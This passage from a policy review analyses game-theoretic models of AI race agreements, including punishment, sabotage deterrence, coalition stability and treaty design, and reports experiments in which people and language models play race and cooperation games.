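In the last row, punishment stops both sides completely. It works even though it slows the punisher as much as the racer, because a careful developer would have lost the prize to a racer anyway. In most models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher.

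But the punishers in this model follow a fixed strategy, which other developers copy if it does well. They don't decide each time whether to punish, so the model doesn't show that a real company would stop its own work to stop a rival. Punishment also tends to undermine itself, because once everyone is careful, developers that would punish a racer do no better than those that wouldn't. The developers that wouldn't punish can then spread by chance, which lets racers return until punishers displace them again.

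Rewards work by speeding up other careful developers, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If helping costs the giver k and speeds up the recipient by g, rewarders do better than racers when the risk of disaster is above

1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, a reward that raises the recipient's speed by 3 and lowers the giver's by 1.5 reduces the threshold from 78% to 44%. Unlike punishment, rewards help only if g is greater than k. A careful developer does best by accepting rewards without giving any, so rewarders remain rare, although they help careful developers to replace racers.

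In the dilemma region, where developers would be better off with mutual restraint but tend to race, punishment usually reduces racing at least as much as rewards do. Rewards reduce it more when they require a large sacrifice from the giver but are very effective, as in the example above. If developers can use both, the results are similar to those for punishment alone.

Punishment can also suppress development that society would want. If s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is below 33%, racers create more value than careful developers, even after allowing for disasters. Punishment that is effective and burdens the punishers little still drives the racers out, because it lets the punishers win the race. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties when the danger is known to be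 high.

That advice is reasonable for ordinary products, where a failure mostly hurts the company responsible. It is less convincing for frontier AI, where the public may want restraint even if developers gain from racing. The model also assumes that faster development is harmless if it is careful, whereas speed itself can be dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Rewards such as access to safety research, or to monitored computing power for harmless uses, would avoid some of this problem.

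### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They might begin by covertly degrading a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. The last step would be to threaten assets unrelated to AI.

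Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, relies on the threat of retaliation after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states would threaten sabotage even without the proposal, because none of them would let a rival gain the means to dominate it. The proposal would make their behavior more predictable by having them discuss red lines, agree on a ladder of escalation and accept inspections.

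Unlike resuming the race, which adds to the danger, sabotage can reduce it. With Gan's payoffs, a country that lets a defection go unpunished gets 0.6. Restoring the pause by sabotage would give it 2.5, a gain of 1.9. If sabotage has a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.95, before subtracting losses from the attack and any retaliation. Resuming the race gains the country only 0.4. The gain from sabotage would be the same even if a race between two countries were too dangerous to consider.

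But for the same reason, the threat may not deter much. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, in a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its program whether it gives it up voluntarily or its rival destroys it. The state therefore has little reason to give it up voluntarily. Suppose sabotage returns a cheater to the pause, so that it loses only the 0.6 it spent on development and ends up with 1.9. Successful cheating is worth 3.2 and compliance 2.5, so the chance of stopping the cheater has to be at least 0.7/1.3, or 54%, to deter it, compared with 32% when the punishment is a race. If sabotage works 60% of the time, inspectors would have to detect 90% of defections early enough for sabotage to stop them.

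MIRI doubts that sabotage would be very effective. Developers track a training run closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI, though more slowly. MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

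Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a good argument that sabotage can gain time, but a weaker one that it can sustain an agreement, because an agreement has to make cheating unprofitable.

### Knowing when to strike

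A state also has to know when its rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research by a large fleet of AI systems. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a rival could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. MIRI adds that the last step could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

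Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival where the line is.

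These replies deal better with vague limits than with poor visibility. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A signed agreement would partly solve both problems, because it could set a limit well short of a recursion, such as a cap on training or on unmonitored chips, and provide for inspections from the start. MIRI recommends earlier red lines based on chip production or large concentrations of computing power.

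In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates that if the United States raced to superintelligence, there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgments and concern a world without an agreement, but they show that a threat can be likely to fail even when each step it depends on is fairly likely.

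### Military force

Military force is the fastest answer to a breakout, since missiles could destroy a data center within hours, but it is also the most dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can deter sabotage with threats of its own. The 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be a greater provocation.

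Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of restoring the pause and a 10% chance of starting a war. The strike is worthwhile only if the harm from a war would be less than five times the benefit of restoring the pause. A leader who thinks the alternative is extinction or permanent subjugation might accept those odds, but one who thinks the rival will gain a temporary military advantage probably wouldn't.

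A strike may also fail to end the project. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An agreement that concentrated chips in a few monitored sites would leave fewer targets, but the defector could keep copies of its models and algorithms elsewhere. A secret project might not be at any of the declared sites.

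Milder punishments may disappear as AI advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI systems could make data centers much harder to hack or infiltrate, which would leave missiles as the only threat. Rivals would find it hard to believe that a state would start a war over a small violation. If a state suspected a breakout, bad intelligence might lead it to attack the wrong site, and an attack based on false evidence could be worse than the violation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that an open race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they don't say which risk is greater.

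### Sparing a rival that complies

A threat deters a rival only if the rival will be safe when it complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that deterrence needs both a credible threat against an adversary that doesn't cooperate and credible restraint toward one that does.

Root's models for RAND lack that restraint. In his one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China each choose sabotage whatever the other does. Sabotage isn't a punishment for cheating in this game, because a country that complied would suffer it too.

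Mazarr wants both countries to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its own program, so that nobody could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable. Mazarr's approach makes most sense if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects, because no single defection would then be decisive. If a breakout is possible, hiding and dispersing chips would make an agreement harder to verify and a cheater harder to stop.

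Automatic penalties could make both the threat and the restraint more believable, because nobody would have to decide whether to impose them after the event. *Demonstrating Restraint* speculatively suggests a mechanism that would lock or gradually degrade important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if there were credible evidence of an American first strike. A similar mechanism could penalize a country that broke a limit on AI development. The two sides could not then agree to forgive the violation, but a false alarm would also trigger the penalty. The United States could try to escape by training new AI systems without the mechanism. The paper proposes making the development of such systems another trigger, which would work only if somebody detected them.

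## What changes with many members, unequal members and outsiders?

Two rivals that have signed an agreement can keep to it or cheat. When many developers or states could sign, each can also stay out. An outsider breaks no promise by racing, and it still benefits if the others' restraint makes a disaster less likely.

### Who gains by joining or leaving

Economists first worked out this problem for cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. The other firms sell at the same high price without cutting their own output, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, which other firms encourage but don't join.

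A cartel can survive even when outsiders earn more than its members. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). A member's exit would lower the price, so the member would earn less after leaving than outsiders earn today. If the price would fall far enough, the member stays. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, but it may be very small. In their example, the only stable cartel has three firms, whether the industry has four firms or four thousand.

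In an AI agreement, the shared benefit is greater safety instead of a high price. Outsiders also face a lower risk of disaster, but without the competitive disadvantage of following the safety restrictions. A member stays only if its own exit would raise the risk enough to outweigh the advantage of leaving.

### Why large agreements often achieve little

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives an example with five identical countries. If z of them cooperate, each cooperating country gets 3z − 4 and each other country gets 3z. A country loses 4 by cooperating and gains only 3 in return, so no country does it alone. But each country would get 11 if all five cooperated and 0 if none did. Barrett assumes that countries that sign a treaty choose whatever is best for them as a group and then keep their word.

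Even so, only two countries sign. Each gets 2, while the three outsiders get 6 each. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating and both would get 0. No outsider joins, because it would get 5 instead of 6. The table applies Barrett's formula to other costs of cooperating.

| Cost of cooperating | Countries that sign | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all five cooperated |
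|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

All five countries sign only when the burden of cooperating almost outweighs the benefit. If one country refused, the other four would then give up too, so none can free-ride. When cooperation demands little and brings large benefits, the others continue without the country that refuses, so it can free-ride on their efforts. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small.

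Repeating the game doesn't raise the limit. Suppose three countries cooperate at a cost of 4 each. One cheats, then offers to make amends by cooperating while the other two don't. Those two would get 3 each by punishing the cheater this way and 5 each by forgiving it at once, so they forgive it. With only two countries, the victim gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so the punishment is credible.

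Other models of environmental treaties, beginning with Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), give about equally pessimistic results. According to the review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), two or three countries typically join without an extra incentive. Under the most common assumptions about costs and benefits, at most four join, however many countries there are.

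Partial restraint may achieve less with AI than with pollution. The air gets somewhat cleaner even if only two of five countries stop polluting, but if four of five stop developing superintelligence, the fifth might still cause the disaster or win the race. The restraint of the four could then be worth very little, so they would have good reason to give up if the fifth refused, as in the last row of the table. This removes the temptation to free-ride, but it also allows a single country that doesn't believe in the danger to end the agreement.

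### Trade measures and minimum membership

A treaty could be written to take effect only once all five countries have signed. If the countries believed this clause would be enforced, then in the example with a cost of 4, each would choose between 11 for signing and 0 for refusing, and all would sign. But if one refused, the other four could get 8 each by going ahead without it, and the country that refused would get 12. A minimum membership deters free-riding only if the countries that have signed would abandon the treaty when too few others joined. Barrett suspects that in most treaties such a clause helps countries coordinate but doesn't deter anyone.

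Trade measures lower the outsider's payoff directly. In the example, a country that joins loses 1 on balance, so any penalty above 1 will bring it in. Suppose each member refuses to sell AI chips to outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4 without affecting the members' payoffs. An outsider then loses 0.8 and stays out when there are two members, but loses 1.6 and joins when there are four.

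A two-member agreement and a five-member agreement are now both stable. A rule that the treaty starts once four countries have signed could move countries from the small agreement to the large one. The rule doesn't rely on an empty threat, because with four members, none wants to leave and the fifth country wants to join.

Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring countries from free-riding on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. A chip embargo on a country outside an AI agreement would also slow that country down, which most trade sanctions don't do. However, members that make chips would lose sales, and might prefer to keep selling.

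Members could also charge a country for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can make a larger coalition stable. But an exit cost binds only countries that have joined, and a country that expects to want to leave may never join.

### A restricted coalition against an unrestricted outsider

A partial agreement also has to survive competition with whoever stays out. Suppose a coalition holds a share k of the world's AI computing power, and its restrictions cost it a fraction h of its effectiveness. A single unrestricted outsider holds the rest. The coalition's effective power is k(1 − h) and the outsider's is 1 − k, so the coalition stays ahead if

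k > 1/(2 − h).

With h = 0.3, it needs about 59%. The table shows how large a member it could lose if it started with 70%.

| Loss of effectiveness, h | Share the coalition needs | Largest member it can lose to the outsider | Largest member it can lose if that member helps neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 17% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 11% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3% | 10% |

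With h = 0.3, any member that holds more than about 11% can end the coalition's lead by changing sides. This gives it bargaining power, since the others would concede a lot to keep it. It also has a reason to stay, like a firm whose exit would bring down the cartel's price. A member with 2% has neither. If it leaves, the coalition is still well ahead, so it can race and keep most of the protection. But if six such members leave for this reason, the coalition falls to 58% and loses its lead.

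A large member's reason to stay in the coalition depends on what it expects to happen if it leaves. Its departure would end the coalition's lead, which is a reason to stay if it fears an unrestricted race. But because its departure could also decide who wins the race, it will be tempted to leave if the outsider offers it a share of the victory.

The calculation assumes that power is proportional to computing power, which may be too favorable to the coalition. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. If h is a loss of research speed, the coalition then needs 67% of the computing power instead of 59%, and a member with just 3% could end the coalition's lead by changing sides.

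The members must also pool their work. American firms hold roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement binding all of them and nobody else would resemble the example. But if seven members with 10% each worked separately, each would have an effective share of only 7%, and a united outsider with 30% would be far ahead of each of them, though the outsiders would probably be divided too.

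### What another lab does to the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan examines how the number of labs affects the race. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. One lab wins a commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning is higher the earlier it finishes the takeoff.

A lab slows down by another month only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. With N labs, the reduction it requires is

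Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, this comes to 8.3% a month, meaning that a month's delay must lower the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

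| | Reduction in danger required per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan's result points in the same direction as Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams cut more corners when there are more of them. The sizes of the effects depend on Gan's assumption that the risk is 75% when three labs race. If that risk were 25%, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

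The table also assumes that four labs together are no more dangerous than two if all spend the same share on research. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the required reductions are about 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four labs. Adding a fourth lab then makes each lab slightly more careful. Total risk still rises as labs are added in Gan's simulations of up to five labs, because more labs could cause the catastrophe.

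A partial agreement achieves much less than a common rule here. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction all three could achieve together.

The outsiders might even speed up. When one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning it. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four, so an additional lab makes it less likely that outsiders will also slow down.

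Gan finds that sharing research could slow the race without any limit on speed. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each lab would face all the danger its own research creates. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. If the contest disappeared but the labs kept their findings private, they would spend 0.33% on research and the risk would be 12%.

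Real labs would find this hard to imitate. If they publish late or keep some work private, they can again gain from speed. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read the findings. It also treats the danger as misalignment, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published methods. A coalition could reduce some of these problems by sharing findings only among its members, but a single leak would help every outsider.

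### Leaders, laggards and near-equals

The parties so far have been mostly alike. When one is ahead, the agreement's terms decide which of them is harder to persuade.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause leaves the leader in front. The laggard may race anyway, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% in the earlier example.

Aarne and Petrie instead assume an agreement that treats both sides equally. In their model, restraint is worth 1 and winning is worth 1.5. If the risk of disaster is 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. That is more than 1, so it refuses to sign. If the risk is 20%, it expects only 0.96 from racing, so it signs.

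The leader therefore gives up the most under an agreement that makes unequal parties equal, while the laggard gives up the most under one that freezes their positions. This could be a serious obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, since each would presumably call the other's preferred terms unfair.

Nearly equal rivals should find it easier to agree on terms, but they are also the most tempted to cheat afterwards. As in Gan's pause example, they have no gap to close first, so secret work puts them ahead.

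### Paying a reluctant party

If an agreement makes the parties better off as a group, those that gain most can compensate the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that would rather race. In their model, with a 10% risk of disaster, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.27 from an open race and 1 from restraint. Handing over 0.1 would win the leader's consent and still leave the laggard far better off than in a race.

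In Roussel and colleagues' example, the leader would compensate the laggard for pausing. Suppose a catastrophe is three times as bad for each state as a safe win is good. If the laggard races alone, it gains only about 0.03, while the leader loses about 0.43. A promise of about 4% of the leader's winnings is enough to make the laggard pause if the share depends on pausing. If the leader promises a share regardless of what the laggard does, it has to offer about 12%, because the laggard can then race and still collect when it loses.

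Even a laggard that sees no danger would pause in exchange for about 30% of the leader's winnings, as long as it got nothing if it raced. The leader would still come out ahead after paying.

This bargain requires the laggard to trust the eventual winner, which would have no need to keep its promise once it had a decisive advantage, just as a defector has no need to fear punishment after a breakout. Benefits that arrive during the agreement are more believable. The leader could give a laggard access to its AI models, or to chips in monitored data centers, and withdraw the access if the laggard cheated. Access to models is probably safer, since a laggard could seize the chips and use them to race.

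Side payments can also compensate members for the burden of inspections. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring must be strict enough to deter every member from cheating but light enough for every member to accept. As membership grows, the member most tempted to cheat determines the minimum level of monitoring, and the member that inspections hurt most determines the maximum.

Suppose a third country could join Gan's pause at the start, with the same payoffs as the others except that inspections reduce its payoff by twice as much because it has more secrets to protect. The monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce its payoff by 1.72, which is more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. It would refuse to join unless the others made up the difference of 0.22. They could do so and still benefit, since each has a net gain of 0.64 after subtracting the burden of its own monitoring.

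Differences between countries can also help a coalition grow. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) cites research in which countries can form larger and more beneficial coalitions when their costs and benefits differ. But Grabisch and colleagues describe another model in which the large coalitions consist mostly of countries that contribute little, so pollution hardly falls. An AI treaty could likewise attract many countries that were never going to build advanced AI.

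Payments also give countries a reason to hold out for more. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that coordination becomes harder as AI development spreads, because there are more parties to satisfy. If several parties can each end the coalition's lead, each can demand most of the gain, and their combined demands may exceed the total gain.

### How one proposed treaty would treat outsiders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues rewards countries for joining and treats those that don't severely. Only members could own or make AI chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence, and only under supervision. Members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China even when the buyer was a member, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave.

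At first, outsiders could still rent chips in member countries through the cloud, since inspectors would be watching those chips. Members could later cut off access to the chips and to AI models if they needed to put more pressure on outsiders. The draft encourages but does not require members to look for dangerous AI projects in outside countries.

An outsider that tried to build superintelligence would face the same penalties as a member that cheated, up to sabotage, seizure of its chips or attacks on its data centers as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would face the same threats as any other outsider.

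These rules discourage free-riding by making it worse to stay outside and by imposing heavy losses on members that leave. They should work best on countries that buy their chips from members. They would work less well on China, which is developing its own chip supply chain, and other countries could hardly force the United States to join. Scher and colleagues therefore start with these two countries. They expect that the two could bring in nearly every other state, but that without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

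The two founders would have more power than the other members. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services. Other countries may well resent this, but the founders can bargain for these powers because the agreement would end if either left.

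It is less certain whether outsiders would believe the threats. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. That is plausible for a chip embargo, or for action against a weak state. Members would also promise not to treat each other's justified attacks on a forbidden project as aggression. But an outsider would have made no such promise, and one with nuclear weapons could retaliate.

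## Do people and AI models play these games as the theory predicts?

The arguments so far assume that each party works out its best reply and plays it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play for money in a version of Han and colleagues' race.

### A race for a £2 prize

Each player runs a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves the company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps and earns more that round. After each round, both players see what the other chose and who is ahead. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

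Only a player who won or tied could suffer a disaster, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a disaster was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Suppose first that each player picks Safe or Unsafe at the start and never changes. Two Safe players expect 59 points each (R), and a Safe player facing an Unsafe one expects 5.4 (S). An Unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − p) points against a Safe player and 68 × (1 − p) against another Unsafe one, where p is the maximum risk. Both playing Unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium if p is below about 0.515, and both playing Safe is the only one if p is above about 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria.

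| Maximum risk | T | P | Game between fixed strategies | Confidence in the rival that restraint requires | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | Deadlock | Restraint never pays | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 90%, a player should hold back even if it is almost certain that its rival will race, but people chose Unsafe as often as they did when the maximum risk was 60%.

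The prediction changes if players can react to each other. Against somebody who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and then Safe in every later round. That player wins by half a step, and even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of disaster in a nine-round race is only 10%. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Among the four strategies, the only equilibria at 10% and 60% lead to constant racing. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to use tit-for-tat, starting with Safe and then copying each other.

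In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this model's simulation, in which successful strategies spread as they do in Han and colleagues' work. The simulated players chose Unsafe 99% of the time when the risk was 10%, 98% when it was 60% and 2% when it was 90%. Real people chose Unsafe much less often at the two lower risks and far more often at the highest. A noisier version of the simulation fits their choices better, but payoffs have little influence on which strategies spread in that version, so the better fit is weak support for the theory.

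### What changed people's choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how that person played. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10% group, which raced significantly more than the other two groups.

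The remaining findings are less certain because they come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. These analyses cover 2,888 choices by 338 people from the second round onward. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

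Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this is the least certain of the three findings, even though the paper's title emphasizes it. In the fullest analysis, the link appears when both players have just played Safe, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first move. The link between Unsafe choices and the rival's last move is stronger. It shrinks when the analysis allows some pairs to be more prone to racing than others, so part of it may reflect a pattern that a pair had settled into earlier.

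These results suggest that fear of the risk alone is a weak basis for an agreement. At 90%, two players who always raced could expect about 7 points each instead of 59. Participants had passed a test on the rules and saw their own risk on screen in every round, yet more than half of their choices were Unsafe. The rival's behavior seems to have mattered more, which is a reason to let each party see that the others are holding back. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure instead of focusing only on individual risk. They may be right, but their experiment didn't vary competitive pressure, so it can't show that reducing it would help.

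Some of the racing was also sensible. A player who finished behind couldn't suffer a disaster, so racing from behind carried no risk unless the player caught up. If a disaster harmed everyone, finishing behind would not protect a player, but as in Tan's model, that danger might not deter a player who expects the rival to race anyway.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time.

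The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each risk level for the five models with published breakdowns, from 20 players per cell. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
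| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded more to the level of danger than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded most, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the danger was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall average suggests that it also held back at 60%, where two players with fixed strategies do best if both hold back. It therefore comes closest of the seven models to what the simple theory predicts when players reach the better equilibrium.

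People's play varied far more than the models' did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, they found 11 common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the risk level. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent several governments would probably miss much of this variety.

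Instructions could change the models' behavior almost completely. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had essentially no relation to racing. If companies or governments let AI agents make such choices, the wording of the instructions could matter more than the payoffs.

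A legal move also doesn't prove that a model understands the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. That model isn't one of the seven above, and some of those may understand the game much better. But five of the seven are small, inexpensive models, so their results are a poor guide to what the most capable systems would do.

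### Cooperation in realistic stories

Cobben and colleagues tested a wider range of games by turning AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each told from the point of view of someone making a decision. They gave these to 15 models, again pairing each with itself. In theory, self-interested models should defect in every prisoner's dilemma but could cooperate in a stag hunt.

| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in stag hunt |
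|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

On average, the models cooperated slightly more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected, but five of the 15 cooperated less. Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma, so its choices evidently depended on more than its own side's payoff. In the story about autonomous weapons, it advised the defense minister to accept limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast advised acceleration.

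The models acted more selfishly when the game was more explicit. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Tests with bare payoff tables may therefore understate how often a model would recommend restraint in a realistic case, but a model that stops recommending restraint when shown the payoffs is not a dependable adviser.

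The researchers also changed the rules for six of the models. Across all the games, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, the largest gain of any mechanism. Some of that gain may come from models simply doing what the mediator told them. Binding contracts added only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts and messages backfired. Models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which both pressed ahead rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Reassurance can therefore make an agreement less stable if each party would rather race once it is sure that the other will hold back.

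### What happens when players can talk

The race experiment did not let players communicate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, added communication to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Most of their 234 participants played against GPT-5.2, and the rest played against each other. The payoffs were 37 (T), 30 (R), 17 (P) and 0 (S), and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. That is above the 35% grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs, so cooperation can be an equilibrium, although constant defection can be one too.

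Without communication, people cooperated with the AI 49% of the time. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 points less with a human partner than with the AI. These results fit the idea that talk helps players settle on the better of two equilibria. But GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so later chats had little room to improve cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied pairs of people who received slightly unreliable information about each other's moves. According to Anwar and Georgalos, a chat before the game raised cooperation by 53 points in the condition with the best information, and chatting in every round raised it further. Parties to an AI agreement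 with imperfect monitoring may likewise need to keep talking after they sign.

People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time. That can still be enough to deter defection. With these payoffs, permanent cooperation is worth 150 points. Defecting is worth 105 if the partner then defects forever and 157 if the partner forgives at once, so even a 14% chance of permanent punishment makes defecting worth less on average than cooperating. If the gain from defecting were larger, punishment would have to be more reliable.

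### What the experiments leave out

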